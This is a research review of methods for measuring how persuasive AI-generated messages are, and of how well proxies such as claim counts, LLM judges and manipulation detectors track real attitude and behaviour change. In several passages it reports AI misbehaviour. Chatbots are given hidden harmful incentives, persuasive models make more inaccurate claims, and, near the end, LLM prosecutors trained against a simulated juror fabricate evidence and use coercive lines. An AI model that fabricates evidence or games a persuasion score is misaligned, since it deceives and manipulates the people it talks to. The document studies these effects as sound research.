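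The slope fits better for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims and moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across all conditions. The slope predicts a gain of 5.1 points from the additional claims, close to the actual 6.5.

When models made more claims, the claims also tended to be less accurate. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. It therefore made more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation with the facts and evidence prompt, compared with about two with other prompts. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

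The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims increased persuasion. They also told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This lowered attitude change by 0.73 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). But it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show what would happen if a model fabricated much more. A high claim count is therefore a fairly good sign that a conversation is persuasive, but a poor sign that it is informative.

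### Finding out whether a feature persuades

A feature can be a useful proxy without causing persuasion. If claim counts correlate with persuasive effects for any reason, they can help a researcher choose between texts that similar models wrote in similar ways. Whether the feature causes persuasion matters once someone edits a text to raise its score. Adding facts should help if facts persuade, but if persuasive models merely happen to use more facts, padding a weak message with statistics will raise its score without making it more persuasive.

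Hackenburg and colleagues and DeepMind randomly assigned prompts, which shows the effect of the whole instruction, but an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident, write longer replies or cite more sources. To isolate the effect of the facts, a researcher could take a message with five claims and write two longer versions of it. One would add ten new claims, and the other would use the same number of words to restate the original five. Both would argue for the same position in the same tone, and the researcher would check that they matched in readability and emotional wording. The researcher would then randomly assign people to read one version or no message, and ask them to report their attitudes.

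If each claim really adds 0.30 points, the version with ten more claims should be 3 points more persuasive. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,570 people per version, or about 565 if the researcher also measures attitudes beforehand. The researcher can test other features with the same people, for example by also randomly varying whether each version contains an appeal to fear. Every reader then contributes to the estimates of both effects.

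Studies of cues in conversation need a further safeguard, because the model might otherwise use fear appeals mostly on stubborn people. The program could decide at random, at a fixed turn, whether the next reply will include a fear appeal. The people who receive one and the people who don't would then have been equally stubborn, on average, up to that point.

Either test would need more than one pair of texts, since ten facts may persuade readers about pensions but not about immigration. There is good reason to expect such differences, because O'Keefe and Hoeken found wide variation in human-written messages.

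## Can a language model predict what will persuade people?

Claim counts and readability scores each measure one aspect of a message. Researchers can instead have a language model read the whole message and rate how persuasive it is.

How good such a score is depends on what the model is predicting. Studies have tested models on at least three tasks: predicting which text readers will prefer, detecting manipulative language, and predicting how much people's attitudes will change. A model that compares two fundraising letters may correctly predict that readers will prefer the one that makes them feel guilty, and correctly flag its appeal to guilt as manipulative, but still be wrong about which letter wins more support for the charity. LLMs can predict preferences about as well as a typical reader. They are much less reliable at predicting attitude change, and most manipulation detectors provide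 almost no information about it.

### Predicting what readers prefer

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes an LLM write an argument in steps, each with a chosen subtopic and rhetorical structure. One step in an argument for banning single-use plastics might have to cover the success of existing bans and begin with "For example". LLM judges compared the finished arguments in pairs, and the researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. They then identified which sequences of steps were associated with high scores and used them to write new arguments, which beat randomly generated ones in about 79% of comparisons.

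LLMs judged those comparisons too, so the researchers checked one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, against people on the topic of plastics. Each of the 288 participants saw ten of 50 argument pairs and chose one argument from each. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56% of the time.

The gap between these figures exaggerates the judge's skill, because it's easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. Suppose that 67% of readers prefer the same text in every pair. Two readers picked at random will then make the same choice

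0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56

or 56% of the time, yet each of them agrees with the majority 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini's 72% is therefore only a little better than a typical reader's record. It is also imprecise, since 50 pairs give a 95% interval of about 60% to 84%. Still, this is decent evidence that GPT-5-mini could stand in for a reader in a study of preferences on this topic.

It is not evidence that the judge can predict persuasion, because the participants only chose between arguments. Bamberger and colleagues leave the measurement of belief change to future work. A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. In O'Keefe's review, the higher-rated message was the more effective one in 58% of pairs. If that also held here, and the judge's mistakes about readers' preferences were unrelated to the readers' mistakes about effects, the judge would pick the more effective argument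 in

0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42 ≈ 0.54

or 54% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The judge could do better than this if it disagreed with the majority mainly when the majority was wrong about what persuades, but only a study that measured attitudes could show that.

Other researchers have models predict popularity. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) collected 1.57 million pairs of company tweets for *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. In most pairs, the same account posted both tweets within 45 days and their content was similar, but one got far more likes. Models had to predict which tweet did better, or rewrite the weaker one. The researchers report that small models trained on such pairs can outperform models 13 to 100 times their size.

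Comparing tweets from one account is sensible because it keeps the sender and most of the audience the same. But likes are a poor measure of persuasion. Liking a tweet takes almost no effort, and likes often come from people who already follow the company, so a tweet can collect thousands of them without winning any new customers. The result for small models therefore shows that training can teach a model what gets likes, which may or may not help it change anyone's mind.

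### Detecting manipulation

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation detectors and forecasts of belief change on the same conversations, which they call PUPPET. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none. On money questions, a harmful incentive was to encourage unnecessary spending, and a prosocial one was to point out cheaper options. The researchers also gave some versions of the chatbot information about the participant's background and personality.

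Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Agreement rose by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. The table shows how well some of these scores tracked the size of the belief change:

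| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | .137 |
| Manipulation (prompt designed for courtroom dialogue) | .039 |
| Fairness | .018 |
| Lying | .007 |
| Truthfulness | .004 |
| Mental manipulation | −.022 |
| Authenticity | −.049 |

Only the rating of overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation with belief change, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about .06, so the other true correlations are probably no larger than about .1 in either direction.

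This fits DeepMind's finding that manipulative cues can become much more common in policy conversations without a clear effect on beliefs. The detectors can still be useful because, as Shen and colleagues point out, spotting deception is worthwhile in itself, and a chatbot that lies to its users is a problem even if nobody believes it.

This was a somewhat unfair test of the detectors, though, because it counted a move of 20 points away from the chatbot's goal the same as a move of 20 points towards it. The persuasiveness rating also had a correlation of .095 with the signed change in agreement, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot with a prosocial incentive would often have argued against the statement. A better measure would be movement in the direction each chatbot was pushing. GPT-4o was also judging its own conversations, and another model might have detected more.

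### Predicting how far beliefs move

Shen and colleagues next asked four models to predict the belief change directly. Each model read the conversation, the statement and the participant's starting rating, and predicted the final rating. The last column of the table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average predicted change (actual: 3.3) | Typical error (points) |
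|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .460 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .436 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .409 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .384 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

Giving the models the participant's demographics and personality scores made little difference, except that DeepSeek's correlation rose to .424.

GPT-4o predicted too little change on average, but Llama and Gemini predicted too much, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right until it also received the participants' profiles. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it says that the models systematically underestimate people's susceptibility. An average is also a poor measure of susceptibility here, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out.

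Llama's predictions of how much each participant's agreement would change were hardly more accurate than a constant guess. Its typical error was 21.9 points, while predicting a rise of 3.3 points for every participant would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Llama was moderately good at telling which participants' agreement would rise more than others' (a correlation of .436), so its predictions could still be useful if someone rescaled them.

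Even the correlations may owe a lot to the starting ratings. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Part of this is chance, and part is that someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. Suppose that the ratings before and after have the same spread and correlate at ρ. A forecast that uses only the starting rating, and predicts that high ratings will fall and low ones will rise, then correlates with the actual change at

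√((1 − ρ) / 2)

This comes to .39 if ρ is .7 and .45 if ρ is .6. A program could therefore match most of the correlations in the table without reading the conversation. The models' results would be more convincing if they were reported next to the result for the starting rating alone, calculated from the same participants.

The conversation may also have affected how well the models did. GPT-4o's correlation was .54 when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and the participant's profile, while all four models did worst (.18 to .34) when the chatbot had a prosocial incentive and the profile. But each of these groups had only about 170 people, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

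The models also had access to what participants wrote. If a participant types "I hadn't thought of that, you're right", the model is partly detecting a change of mind that has already happened rather than predicting it. This is fine for checking finished conversations for undue influence, the use Shen and colleagues have in mind, but a campaign has no replies to analyze when it chooses a message. The correlations are also calculated across people, each of whom had a different conversation. A measure can identify which people change their minds without identifying which messages change them, as O'Keefe argued about ratings.

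### How much of the failure is noise?

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt at model-based scoring in April 2024. They asked 3,832 people for their views before and after reading an argument. The arguments were about 250 words long, written by people or by Claude models, and covered 28 topics chosen because few people had firm opinions about them. They also had models go through a similar procedure in place of the participants. They reported that the models' scores did not correlate well with the human results, but gave no figure.

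Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the understanding of people that the task requires. There is some independent evidence that models are too easily persuaded. According to Noels and colleagues, Agarwal and Khanna found that a confident debater could persuade LLM judges to choose a known falsehood over the truth. But a model that agreed too readily with everything would mainly score all arguments too high, and might still rank them correctly.

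A simpler explanation is that the human results were too noisy for anything to predict well. Only three people read each argument. In the data that Anthropic released, two people who read the same argument and started from the same rating changed their ratings in only weakly similar ways, with a correlation of about .205. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability of an average of three readers:

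3 × 0.205 / (1 + 2 × 0.205) ≈ 0.44

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, about .66. If a model's scores correlated at .5 with the arguments' true effects, their correlation with the measured effects would therefore have been only about .33, which a researcher could easily describe as poor.

The real ceiling was probably even lower, because part of the .205 comes from people's starting ratings rather than the argument. Someone who starts at 7, the top of the scale, can't become more supportive, while someone who starts at 2 has plenty of room. Two people who start at the same rating will therefore change by somewhat similar amounts whatever they read. If only .1 came from the argument, the reliability would be .25 and the ceiling .5.

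Comparing a model with a person is fairer than comparing it with a perfect score. When three GPT models predicted how individual readers in the released data changed their views, their correlations were also weak, but not far below the correlation between two readers. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence that LLMs can't recognise persuasive arguments. A better test would use more readers. At the level of agreement found here, about 16 per argument would raise the ceiling to .9.

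### Replies that did change someone's view

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a different kind of outcome, the deltas that people on ChangeMyView award to replies that change their view. They paired each of 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. Eight LLMs, each playing the person who wrote the post, read every reply separately and said whether it had changed their view.

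The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In this test half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 50% however often a model said yes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right about 58.9% of the replies, which gives

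κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.178

The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of .079, or about 54% correct.

A model's yes or no is poor evidence that a message works, because the answer depends on which model is used and how the task is worded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered yes for 84% of the replies that had earned a delta, but also for 75% of those that had not. For GLM-4.7, the figures were only 38% and 27%. A developer testing a chatbot's arguments could therefore conclude that most of them persuade people or that most fail, depending on the model. All eight models also answered yes less often when they judged the replies as outside observers instead of playing the person who wrote the post.

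The models might have done better if asked to choose between the two replies in each pair, because even a model that answers yes for almost every reply may still pick the more persuasive one.

A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a stranger's rating, but a missing delta is only weak evidence that an argument failed. The person who wrote the post may have stopped reading, or may already have given someone else a delta for the same argument. Such cases lower every model's kappa. They could also help explain why the LLMs agreed with one another considerably more than with the people who wrote the posts, since good judges will agree with each other more than with the labels if many of the labels are wrong.

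Mislabelled replies are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because people and LLMs responded to different features of the text. Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post were more likely to persuade people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no difference) but less likely to persuade LLMs (0.91). Random labelling errors would weaken the link between new vocabulary and persuasion, but they wouldn't reverse it. People seem to have been more persuaded by arguments they had not already considered. Assertive wording also helped persuade people but made no detectable difference to LLMs.

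Chen and colleagues report that LLMs also underestimate emotional appeals. This finding is less certain because the largest gap was for replies that relied on emotion alone, which made up 1% of the data, or about 60 replies.

GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, did best on the ChangeMyView replies, so later models may do better. But it beat the weakest model by only about five percentage points.

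### Simulated audiences and scores trained on behaviour

Instead of using a score, some researchers simulate the audience by having LLMs play people of different ages, backgrounds and opinions. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and co-workers that did this before testing real people. The simulation predicted that chatbots tailored to each person would lead to significantly more environmentally friendly behaviour. The real participants reported no significant change compared with people who received untailored messages.

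Model-based scores have a poor record in the survey, and the main exception is Kong and co-workers' study of debt collection. They trained a reward model on records of whether people repaid their debts. A reward model scores text so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring text. Its scores correlated highly with experts' ratings, which Noels and colleagues take to suggest that training on real behaviour makes automated scores more valid.

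Training on behaviour is a good idea, but this result doesn't yet show that it works. The reward model learned from repayments, but its reported accuracy is its agreement with experts' opinions. Experts also rated the chatbot trained with it, scoring it above human debt collectors. Experts may be wrong about what persuades people, as Broockman and colleagues found for political practitioners, though debt collectors get faster feedback on whether their words worked.

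A stronger check would compare the scores with repayments in conversations that the model had not seen. But repayment also depends heavily on whether people have the money, so a model could predict it accurately by recognising debtors who mention a steady job, without learning anything about which messages persuade. Randomly assigning the messages would separate their effect from the debtors' ability to pay.

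The best evidence that a model can pick out persuasive text comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British political conversations. Letting a reward model choose each reply made open-source LLMs more persuasive, and the increase was about a quarter of the average effect across all the conversations. The study measured people's attitudes rather than their opinions of the replies.

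## How should a proxy be chosen, tested and reported?

The right measure depends on the claim. A company can find out whether people enjoy its chatbot by asking users if they liked it, but a government would need a different measure to find out whether the same chatbot could swing a referendum.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The table lists five common claims, the least evidence that would support each one, and the strongest claim a researcher could honestly make with only a proxy measure.

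| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording that a proxy permits |
|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer it | Members of the intended audience compare it with a named alternative, without knowing the authors | "Readers chose text A over text B in 62% of comparisons" |
| Readers trust it | Random assignment of readers to different texts or labels, then ratings of the source's expertise and honesty | "Readers rated the source as more honest when the label named a doctor" |
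| It changes attitudes | Random assignment to the message or to no message, then a question about the issue itself | "Readers rated the message as more convincing. We did not measure whether their views changed" |
| It changes behaviour | Random assignment, then a record of what people did, such as donating or signing | "Support for the petition rose. We did not measure signing" |
| This model is more dangerous than that one | Random assignment of people to the two models on several topics, with effects on attitudes and behaviour, plus evidence on reach and on willingness to help with harmful requests | "Evaluators preferred model A's replies to model B's in 70% of comparisons" |

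For the claims about preference and trust, ratings directly measure what is being claimed. They are proxies only when someone uses them to support one of the other three claims.

The claim about danger needs the most evidence because a persuasive model does little harm if few people talk to it. In a study described by Noels and colleagues, Chen and co-workers estimated that LLM chatbots persuade about as well per person as human-made video advertisements. But getting voters to talk to a chatbot is expensive, which currently limits how many a campaign could reach. A less persuasive model inside an app that people already use every day could therefore have more influence. Behavioural tasks like DeepMind's petitions and donations measure only the effect per person.

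### Testing a proxy

A researcher who wants to use a proxy as evidence of attitude change should first check that it ranks messages correctly. The test has six steps:

1. Collect many messages of the kind the proxy will have to judge, from several models, prompts and topics. Include some weak ones, since a proxy can't show that it separates good messages from bad if all of them are good.
2. Randomly assign people to read one of the messages or none, and measure their attitudes before and after.
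3. Ask different people to rate the messages, so that one group of sympathetic readers can't raise both scores.
4. Average the ratings and the attitude changes for each message, then correlate these averages across messages. Compare messages only with others on the same topic, because people may both rate messages more generously and change their minds more easily on some topics than on others.
5. Divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, to correct for the experiment's limited precision. Don't correct for noise in the ratings, because a campaign that uses the ratings will have to live with that noise.
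6. Repeat the test on new topics and with text from newer models.

An experiment on this scale is feasible. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared AI writing with human writing by having 7,996 people each read five paragraphs and give their views from 0 to 100 before and after each one. Four of the five paragraphs came from a pool of 800 written by people or AI, so each paragraph in the pool had about 40 readers. If other people also rated how convincing each paragraph was, the same design could test those ratings.

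The number of messages determines how precise the result is. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r across k messages, researchers usually convert it with Fisher's formula

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(k − 3), and convert the two results back. For an observed correlation of .3, z is 0.31. With 40 messages the margin is 0.32, which gives an interval of about −.01 to .56. The proxy could be useless or very good. With 100 messages the margin is 0.20 and the interval is .11 to .47, which at least rules out a useless proxy.

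For a fixed number of participants, it is usually better to test more messages with fewer readers each. Suppose that a proxy's true correlation with persuasive effects is .5, that the effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 30. The researcher can afford 40,000 people:

| Messages | People per message | Expected correlation | 95% interval | Interval after correcting for noise |
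|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,600 | .40 | .01 to .69 | .01 to .86 |
| 100 | 400 | .28 | .09 to .45 | .15 to .81 |
| 400 | 100 | .16 | .06 to .25 | .19 to .80 |

The study with 400 messages would report the lowest correlation, but it would give the most precise estimate once the researcher corrected for noise. Even with 40,000 people, the researcher couldn't tell whether the proxy was weak or excellent. The real uncertainty would be a little greater, because the noise ceiling is also an estimate.

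Skipping the sixth step is risky even after a good result, as Hewitt and colleagues' analysis of campaign advertisements shows. Research assistants coded features such as tone, emotion, the type of speaker and whether the advertisement cited facts. The researchers then ran 39 checks of whether a feature predicted persuasive effects consistently across elections. Only one feature, how "pushy" the advertisement was, passed, and it predicted how favourably people saw the candidate but not how they would vote. It was also among the features the assistants agreed on least. Features that looked useful in 2018 often failed in 2020, so a proxy that works on one set of LLM messages may well fail on the next.

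### What choosing by proxy gains

Suppose a charity writes ten messages and uses the one that scores highest on a proxy. Compared with picking at random, its expected gain is

gain = 1.54 × r × σ

where r is the proxy's message-level correlation with persuasive effects and σ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects. The 1.54 comes from taking the highest of ten draws from a bell curve. If σ is 1 point and r is .25, the correlation implied by O'Keefe's 58%, the gain is

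1.54 × 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.4 points

A perfect measure would gain 1.54 points. Hewitt and colleagues found spreads of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 points in three sets of election advertisements. With those spreads, the proxy would gain about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively.

When σ is 1, an experiment with 400 people per message, or 4,000 in total, would gain about 0.85 points, twice as much as the proxy. The charity could do better by combining the two. If it wrote 100 messages and ran the experiment on the ten with the highest ratings, the ratings would add about 0.4 points and the experiment another 0.8. Testing all 100 messages on the same 4,000 people would gain only about 0.5. Ratings are therefore worth using as a first filter even if they are weak, provided the charity uses an experiment to make the final choice. If the ratings turned out to be useless, the charity would lose the money spent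 collecting them but would still gain about as much as from testing ten messages picked at random.

For large campaigns, experiments can easily pay for themselves. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that paid $15,000 to produce each advertisement and $2.50 per test participant. Campaigns did best when they spent roughly 10–13% of their media budget on testing. Testing gained about 15,000 votes for a campaign with $5 million and about 1,600 for one with $1 million. These figures depend on the untested assumption that, outside the survey, differences between advertisements shrink in proportion to their average effect. A small charity has less to gain from an experiment, so relying on a proxy is easier to justify.

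### When the proxy becomes the target

The formula assumes that the correlation stays the same however strict the selection is, but it will be lower among messages that have already been strictly filtered. If ratings correlate at .5 with effects across all messages, they correlate at only about .23 within the top tenth by rating. Those messages have similar ratings, so the differences in their effects come mostly from things the ratings don't measure. A correlation from a varied set of messages is therefore a poor guide to how well ratings can distinguish between the top-rated ones.

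Writing messages to score well can do more damage. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for economic policy, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Elephant in the Room* (2024) applies it to reward models. According to the textbook-style account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training an LLM hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually make its answers score worse on a better one, even though their score on the imperfect model may keep rising.

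*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied a case of this kind using criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One LLM played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence on record. Another played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The researchers trained the prosecutor to maximize that probability.

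With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for one small model (Qwen3-4B) and from 37 to 86 for a larger one (Qwen3-8B). The prosecutors also fabricated more evidence, going from about one claim per trial to more than six, and became more coercive, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". That line seems better suited to an LLM that has to report a number than to a human juror.

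No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated juror became a worse guide to human opinion, since invented evidence might persuade people too. But it shows that the same score can mean something different after training. At the start, a high score mostly reflected arguments with about one invention per trial, but by the end it came with several. Telling the models which tactics were off limits helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. When the researchers instead deducted points for each kind of misleading or coercive tactic, the use of these tactics fell by more than half, but the models also improved much less at persuading the juror.

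Optimising a proxy can work. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a reward model made LLMs more persuasive, but it only chose among a dozen or so replies, which gives an LLM fewer chances to exploit the reward model's errors than training does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained system against human judgements that were not used in training. For persuasion, those checks should measure attitudes, because a panel's opinion of the messages would only be a second proxy.

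### What proxies are good for

Proxies are more reliable when they aren't used to rank messages by effect. Clarity ratings, for example, can screen out bad drafts. If a third of readers misunderstand a leaflet on vaccine side effects, its author should fix it before paying for an experiment. It makes sense to set a minimum score and treat every draft above it as equal, because a very clear message may persuade no better than a fairly clear one.

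Ratings and comments can also show how people received a message. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which Ataguba and co-workers asked people about diet plans written by ChatGPT. People rated the system as persuasive because it was flexible and personal. In interviews, though, they complained that the plans cited no sources and sometimes didn't suit their culture, and they said they would follow the advice only if a human professional endorsed it. A designer can learn what to change from these complaints, but not from an average attitude score.

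Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, make a similar case for reading the conversations themselves. They analysed transcripts from DebunkBot, a chatbot that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some people who resisted thought the chatbot was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another distrusted the government sources it relied on. A new experiment could test whether other sources might have worked better for that person.

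A third use is to find receptive audiences. If O'Keefe is right that people who are close to changing give higher ratings, a campaign could use ratings to decide whom to approach. It would have to separate them from people who already agree, for example by asking about their attitude first. But people who already agree can also be worth approaching. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support a cause, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. A charity that wants signatures might therefore benefit from contacting the people who liked its message most, even if the message didn't change their minds. To test this, it could collect ratings of one message, then randomly choose which raters receive a different one and compare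 its effect on high and low raters.

### Attitude change in a survey is a proxy too

So far, this section has judged ratings against attitude change measured in a survey, a standard that Wardle and colleagues consider too narrow. Most LLM studies measure opinions minutes after a single message or conversation, whereas communication researchers also care about lasting beliefs, behaviour and how people look for information. Wardle and colleagues also argue that researchers can't control the treatment in a trial when an LLM generates each reply during the conversation. In the DebunkBot study, for example, one paragraph of instructions led to 1.4 million words of conversation.

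Such a trial can estimate the average effect of talking to the chatbot even if no two conversations are the same, though they are right that it can't explain why a conversation worked. Their objections are also no reason to prefer ratings, since people usually give those minutes after reading too.

People may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuaded people less when they disclosed that they were trying to persuade. If people were mainly trying to please, disclosure should have increased persuasion, although they might want to please a researcher and not a chatbot. Demand effects also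 matter less when comparing two persuasive messages, because they should raise both results by about the same amount. Ratings are no safer, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may overstate persuasion because people give socially desirable answers.

A more serious limitation is that persuasive effects may fade, and few LLM studies follow participants up to check. The results of those that do are fairly encouraging. According to Noels and colleagues, the DebunkBot conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the reduction was still present two months later. Three studies of political attitudes or candidate preferences contacted participants again after about a month or longer and found that part of the change had lasted.

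These studies show that effects can last, but they don't show that the message that works best on the day still works best a month later. Suppose message A raises support by 5 points and loses 60% of its effect within a month, while message B raises it by 4 points and loses 30%. A month later, A's effect is 2 points and B's is 2.8. Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether some messages fade faster than others. A campaign with enough money should therefore survey people again before choosing between top messages with similar initial effects.

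### Do attitudes predict behaviour for AI persuasion?

The strongest challenge to using attitudes as a proxy comes from the two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs, and tried to get them to sign with their name and email address. These conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 people) and 19.7 points in the second (9,950 people), compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

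The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and .18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Fisher's formula gives 95% intervals of about −.47 to .55 and −.60 to .79. These results are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one, so the paper overstates its findings when it calls the effects "uncorrelated".

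The results for one strategy, telling the models to give people information about the issue, are more convincing. This strategy changed attitudes the most, as in earlier research, but in the second experiment it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. With about 1,000 people in each group, this gap is too large to be due to chance. Information may persuade people that a cause is good without giving them a reason to act today.

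This seems to contradict the close match between attitudes and behaviour that O'Keefe found. His evidence is far broader, but it comes from variations in ordinary messages. Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies for live conversation, some of which aimed directly at action. Helping someone plan when to sign a petition could well get them to sign without changing their opinion of it. The petition experiments also don't report a correlation for intentions, which usually predict behaviour better than attitudes do.

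Larger differences between persuaders may carry over to behaviour more reliably. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI did better at changing attitudes in one experiment and at raising real donations in another. So measuring attitude change can show which persuader is better, even if it poorly predicts which of several AI strategies will get people to act. Researchers who want to claim an effect on behaviour should measure behaviour, or at least ask about intentions. For claims about opinions, a randomised experiment with an attitude question is still the better standard, because it measures opinions.

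### What to report

Small changes to a prompt can change how an LLM argues, so Wardle and colleagues want researchers to publish their full prompts, the model version and any rules for editing the output. They also recommend preregistering the prompts and the plan for analysing transcripts, and repeating the study with other prompts and models where possible.

Studies that use a proxy should also report the exact question, including whether it asked about the rater or about other people. They should describe who the raters were and what they already thought about the issue, and report how many messages were tested and how many were discarded. If a researcher generates 50 messages and reports the rating of the best one, that rating will be partly luck, so new raters should rate the chosen message.

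If the researchers have tested the proxy, they should report the message-level correlation and its interval next to the main result. They might write: "Readers rated the model's 50 messages 0.3 points higher out of 5 than the charity's 50. Across all 100 messages, ratings from one group of people correlated at .28 with attitude change in another (95% interval .09 to .45)." If they haven't tested it, they should say so in the abstract, because some people will read only that.
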